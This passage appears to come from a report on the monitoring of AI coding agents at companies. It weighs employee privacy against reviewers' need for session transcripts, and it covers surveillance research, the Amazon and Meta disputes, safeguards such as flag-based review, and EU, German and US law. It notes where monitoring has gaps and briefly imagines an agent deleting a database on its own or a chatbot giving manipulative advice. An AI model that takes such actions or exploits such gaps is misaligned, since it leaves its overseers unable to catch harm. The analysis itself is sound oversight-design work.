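One reason employees may avoid monitored agents is that they don't want the company to read what they type. Reviewers need the session record to check what the agent did, but that record also includes the employee's messages. Nobody appears to have tested whether this leads people to use ad hoc agents instead. The closest evidence comes from research on electronic monitoring at work, an experiment on visible AI use, and disputes at Amazon and Meta.

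### What one session shows about an engineer

Suppose the engineer fixing auth.ts works with an agent for a morning and the company stores the full transcript. The session is invented, but nothing in it is unusual:

| Time | What the record contains | What a reader could conclude about her |
|---|---|---|
| 09:12 | She asks what a login token is | She doesn't know something her job assumes |
| 09:20 | She mentions that she changed the file yesterday without running the tests | She made a mistake and skipped a required step |
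| 09:31 to 10:50 | Nothing | She stopped working for 79 minutes |
| 10:50 | She calls a colleague's code unreadable and asks for a polite way to say so | What she thinks of the colleague |
| 10:58 | She asks the agent to hurry because she has a hospital appointment | Something about her health |
| 11:05 | The tests pass after nine requests, three of which she abandoned | She works slowly |

A reviewer looking for a dangerous command needs almost none of this, but would read it while searching. Some of the conclusions about the employee may also be wrong. She could have spent the 79 minutes in a meeting, and the bug may have been hard.

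A company can protect an engineer's remarks by leaving the text out of the record, but the thin export described earlier still shows how many attempts each engineer needs. The company could use those counts to rank its staff, even though it would have lost much of its ability to catch a misbehaving agent.

Some researchers want to make such comparisons deliberately. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Messy Middle*, describe a senior engineer who gets a fix accepted in two or three requests, while a junior one averages nine on the same kind of bug and abandons three. They propose using these "behavioral fingerprints" for coaching, but they haven't yet shown that the coaching works, and they warn that managers could misuse the same figures for ranking or surveillance. In a small trial of their recording tool, covering 51 sessions, sessions averaged 107 turns, so a single transcript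 can give a reader plenty to judge.

### Leaving a harness that works well

The earlier calculation of when employees would stop using the monitored agent counted only time and penalties. Suppose the monitored agent is 30 seconds faster per session than an engineer's personal one, but she would gladly spend two minutes to keep a basic question out of the company's records. She will ask her personal agent instead, and making the monitored one a little faster won't change her mind.

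She can do this while still using the harness for most of her work. If she moves three of her 40 daily sessions to a personal account, her coverage is still 92.5%, which would look excellent in a report to management. But those three may be the sessions in which she is struggling with the work or repairing a mistake she hasn't admitted. If they are four times as likely to be harmful as the others, the formula for q gives 0.76, so about a quarter of her harmful sessions run where nobody can review them.

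The risk could also be lower than average, because a chatbot can answer many embarrassing questions with just an explanation. Repairing a mistake is more worrying, because the agent needs access to the files.

### Research on monitoring at work

Two teams have pooled studies of electronic monitoring. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, an early version of a paper they published in 2022, combined 73 samples with 17,512 people. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction*, combined 70 samples. The two probably share many of the underlying studies, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Both give correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

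| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Performance | 0.05, not clearly different from zero | −0.01 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02, not clearly different from zero | −0.10 |
| Sense that the employer invades privacy | 0.34, from four samples | Not among the outcomes |
| Conduct that breaks workplace norms | Not among the outcomes | 0.09 |

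These effects are small to moderate. If the two groups are the same size and their scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.19 means the average monitored worker is more stressed than about 65% of unmonitored workers. With a correlation of 0.11, the figure is 59%; it would be 50% if the groups did not differ.

Ravid and colleagues also separated studies by the employer's reason for monitoring. When the purpose was to judge performance, monitored workers had worse attitudes to their work (−0.20). When it was safety or administration, their attitudes were very slightly better (0.05), though this came from only three samples. The effect on stress was about the same for performance monitoring (0.15) as for safety and administration (0.16), though the second figure came from four samples, too few to rule out zero. So a company that records agents only for safety, and tells its staff so,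 may avoid some of the resentment but probably not the stress.

*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of more than 100 American employees, in which monitored employees were more likely to ignore instructions, take unapproved breaks and steal equipment. Companies may monitor more closely where staff already misbehave, so the survey can't show that monitoring caused the rule-breaking. The researchers then gave another 200 employees a series of tasks with a chance to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more, but the article doesn't give the size of the effect.

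Thiel and colleagues explain the result by whom participants held responsible. Monitored participants were more likely to hold the person overseeing the surveillance responsible for their own behaviour. They cheated less if the researchers treated them respectfully and paid them as promised. Thiel and colleagues accept, though, that monitoring can deter misconduct when a specific offence brings a quick penalty, as with theft by restaurant staff. Siegel and colleagues cite earlier studies that conflict, some finding less misconduct under monitoring and some more. Their pooled correlation of 0.09 indicates a weak association between monitoring and more misconduct.

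If the responsibility explanation is right, an engineer might check her agent's commands less carefully because she assumes the reviewers will catch anything serious. That would be a drawback of the monitored harness, in addition to any sessions it drives away. Nobody appears to have studied whether this happens with agents.

### How far recording an agent resembles recording a worker

Much of this research comes from settings unlike software engineering. According to Siegel and colleagues, field studies are concentrated in call centres, and one laboratory study had undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Employers in these studies usually measure the worker's own output, whereas someone reviewing agent sessions is mainly interested in what the agent did. The company also records the engineer only while she is using the agent.

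But a transcript can contain more private material than a count of calls. Ravid and colleagues rank monitoring of thoughts and feelings, such as the content of personal email, as the most invasive, ahead of tracking location or task performance. A prompt log partly fits this category, because people think aloud to agents. Companies can also combine it with data they already collect. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) describes email monitoring, web filtering, keyloggers, and software that searches logs for unusual behaviour by staff. A harness that stores only tool calls is closer to the monitoring in the call-centre studies, but storing every prompt and showing it to managers is probably worse for staff than most of that monitoring.

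### When others can see how much AI people use

The best experiment on visible AI use is in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025). In it, 450 American freelancers sorted images, saw an AI recommendation for each, and could then change their answer. A human-resources evaluator's ratings helped decide which 30% would be invited back at double pay. Almog randomly varied whether the evaluator saw only a worker's accuracy or also how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer.

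Workers whose evaluator could see how much they relied on AI switched to its advice in 26.2% of cases, against 30.5% for the others. Their accuracy was also lower, at 76.4% against 79.1%, even though Almog had told them that the evaluator would look for whoever was likely to be most accurate. Reassuring the evaluator about the workers' track records, and telling the workers so, didn't help. Workers had some reason to fear being judged for relying on AI. When they later rated each other, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

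Freelancers labelling images are very different from engineers running agents, and the study didn't measure whether the freelancers turned to a private tool. But an engineer with a personal account could use it to keep getting AI help without hurting her reputation.

At companies that reward AI use, visibility can instead encourage employees to use it more. Amazon uses an internal system called Clarity to track how often employees use AI (Perloff, *How Amazon Tracks Employee AI Usage*). Managers in its cloud division can see each engineer's use on a dashboard and consider it in promotions (Slashdot, *Tech Firms Aren't Just Encouraging Their Workers To Use AI*, 2026). In May, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that employees were running Amazon's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb an internal leaderboard. Amazon later closed the leaderboard, but AI metrics still count (Tilo, *Amazon admits AI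 metrics are flawed but says they still count*, 2026).

The Chinese-language commentary *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that twenty-six employees have sued Meta, alleging that it considered their AI use when choosing whom to lay off in May 2026 and kept counting that use while they were on sick or parental leave. It also describes a ranking of Meta's heaviest AI users that one employee built without being asked, using data on more than 85,000 colleagues. Staff who hear such stories have little reason to believe that logs kept for safety will stay within the safety team.

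### Meta's keystroke programme

The largest recent dispute over recording at an AI developer was about collecting training data, not monitoring agents. In April 2026, Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, which recorded its American employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with occasional screenshots, to teach AI models how people use computers. According to The Next Web (2026), Meta said that the program ran only on a set list of apps and websites and that the data had no other purpose.

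At first, Meta employees couldn't opt out of the software that tracked their keystrokes. They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared that they were training their replacements. By early June, more than 1,500 had signed a petition against it. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. The petition kept growing and reached more than 1,800 signatures.

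The programme continued despite the complaints until June 22, when Meta paused it because anyone at the company could read private conversations, performance data and transcriptions (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) adds that a Meta engineer discovered the problem, and that participation would be optional if the programme returned.

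Keystroke recording is considerably more invasive than an agent transcript, and staff may object less to a log with a clear safety purpose. The leak is more relevant to agent monitoring, because an archive of agent sessions would hold similar material. A promise about the archive's purpose does little to protect staff if the access controls don't work.

### Safeguards and what they cost the monitoring

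The most useful safeguard is probably the offline monitoring described earlier, because people read only the sessions that software flags. Suppose staff run 10,000 sessions a week, ten of them harmful, and the software flags eight of those and 1% of the rest. People would read about 108 sessions and not the other 9,892. If the software flagged only 0.1% of harmless sessions, people would read about ten of those instead of 100, but the software might catch only five of the harmful ones. The company also can't learn what its software misses unless somebody reads a few unflagged sessions, though it could remove the names from those first.

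Limits on who may read the records also matter, especially limits on managers. FAU's *Article published* (2025), a German university's summary of a study by Wolff, Niessen and colleagues, reports how 886 people responded to imagined workplaces. When managers could see the data, participants felt a greater invasion of privacy, were more anxious about evaluation and accepted monitoring less. Because the workplaces were imagined, the results don't show what people would do in real ones. Excluding managers also deprives reviewers of context, since a manager may know that a strange command was part of an engineer's job. A reviewer can usually find this out by asking the engineer, unless the engineer is the suspect.

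Banning the use of session records in performance reviews barely weakens the monitoring, because reviewers aren't looking for slow work. The ban may even make the records more reliable, given what happened with Amazon's leaderboard. The company loses a convenient way to measure staff and has to find another. It also has to say in advance what the ban doesn't cover, such as deliberately switching off a check. Hou and colleagues suggest that managers see only totals for groups above a minimum size, which would still let a company track adoption.

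Deletion dates sacrifice much more evidence. Anthropic discovered January's break-in in August, so a 90-day limit would have erased the transcript months before anyone looked for it. A company could delete what the engineer typed after 90 days and keep the agent's tool calls for longer. But a reviewer who later found a deleted database could not tell whether the engineer had asked for the deletion or the agent had decided on it alone. Replacing her name with a code that only two people together can reverse keeps more of the evidence, but it protects her less because colleagues may recognise her from the text.

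Telling staff about the monitoring takes little effort. Thiel and colleagues cite a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised acceptance by about 70%. Notice does give a dishonest employee a reason to avoid the monitored tool, but anyone planning sabotage would probably assume that a company tool keeps logs. The company can explain what it records and who reads it without publishing the patterns that trigger a flag.

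Hou and colleagues also want recording to be opt-in, with a right to withdraw. That suits coaching but would ruin security monitoring, because people with something to hide would decline. A pause button like Meta's has the same weakness, because an agent can do serious damage in far less than 30 minutes. A better concession would be a company-paid chatbot that has no tools and keeps no log. The engineer could ask it what a login token is, but it couldn't access any files. The company would have no record of any bad or manipulative advice the chatbot gave. Most companies could accept that, but an AI lab testing an unreleased model probably shouldn't.

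### Duties in the EU, Germany and the United States

In the European Union, a session record linked to an employee is personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. As Canale and Soulis explain for their own detection program, the employer must collect no more than its purpose requires and inform employees when it collects the data. If the monitoring is likely to put employees' rights at high risk, the employer must first assess whether the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. Canale and Soulis advise companies to assume that a program scanning every laptop hourly needs this assessment. A harness that stores everything an engineer types surely needs one too.

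An employer can't simply rely on consent as its legal basis for monitoring, because employees are rarely free to refuse. Canale and Soulis point out that clicking to acknowledge a notice shows only that the employee received the information. The employer needs another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest in security. The GDPR also limits how much data the employer can collect, which conflicts with the case for recording everything. A company that keeps records of harmless sessions for a year has to justify doing so, and its best argument is probably late discoveries like Anthropic's.

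Some countries also give staff representatives a role. In France, companies with at least 50 employees must inform and consult the works council, an elected staff body, before they introduce a means of monitoring employees' activity. German works councils have a stronger right, co-determination, under Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act. It covers technical systems that monitor behaviour or performance, and the courts apply it to any system capable of this, whatever the employer intends. A German company with a works council therefore needs an agreement with it before switching on session recording, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides can't reach one. The council can use the negotiations to demand the safeguards above.

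This can make unmonitored AI use legally easier to allow. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts. The employer couldn't see what ChatGPT recorded, so the court found no monitoring that required negotiation. A German company that wants to record its agents should start talks with its works council early, or its engineers may spend months using personal accounts during the negotiations.

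American employers have much more freedom. No federal law generally requires them to consult staff before monitoring work computers, although a company with a union may have to bargain over it. A New York law passed in 2021 requires transparency about electronic monitoring, according to DMEC's *Weighing In on Electronic Performance Monitoring*. In leaflets against the keystroke programme, Meta's employees instead cited the National Labor Relations Act, which protects workers who organise to improve their conditions. A company with engineers in Munich and New York may find it simplest to apply the German agreement to everyone, since colleagues who share a codebase will often appear in each other's sessions.
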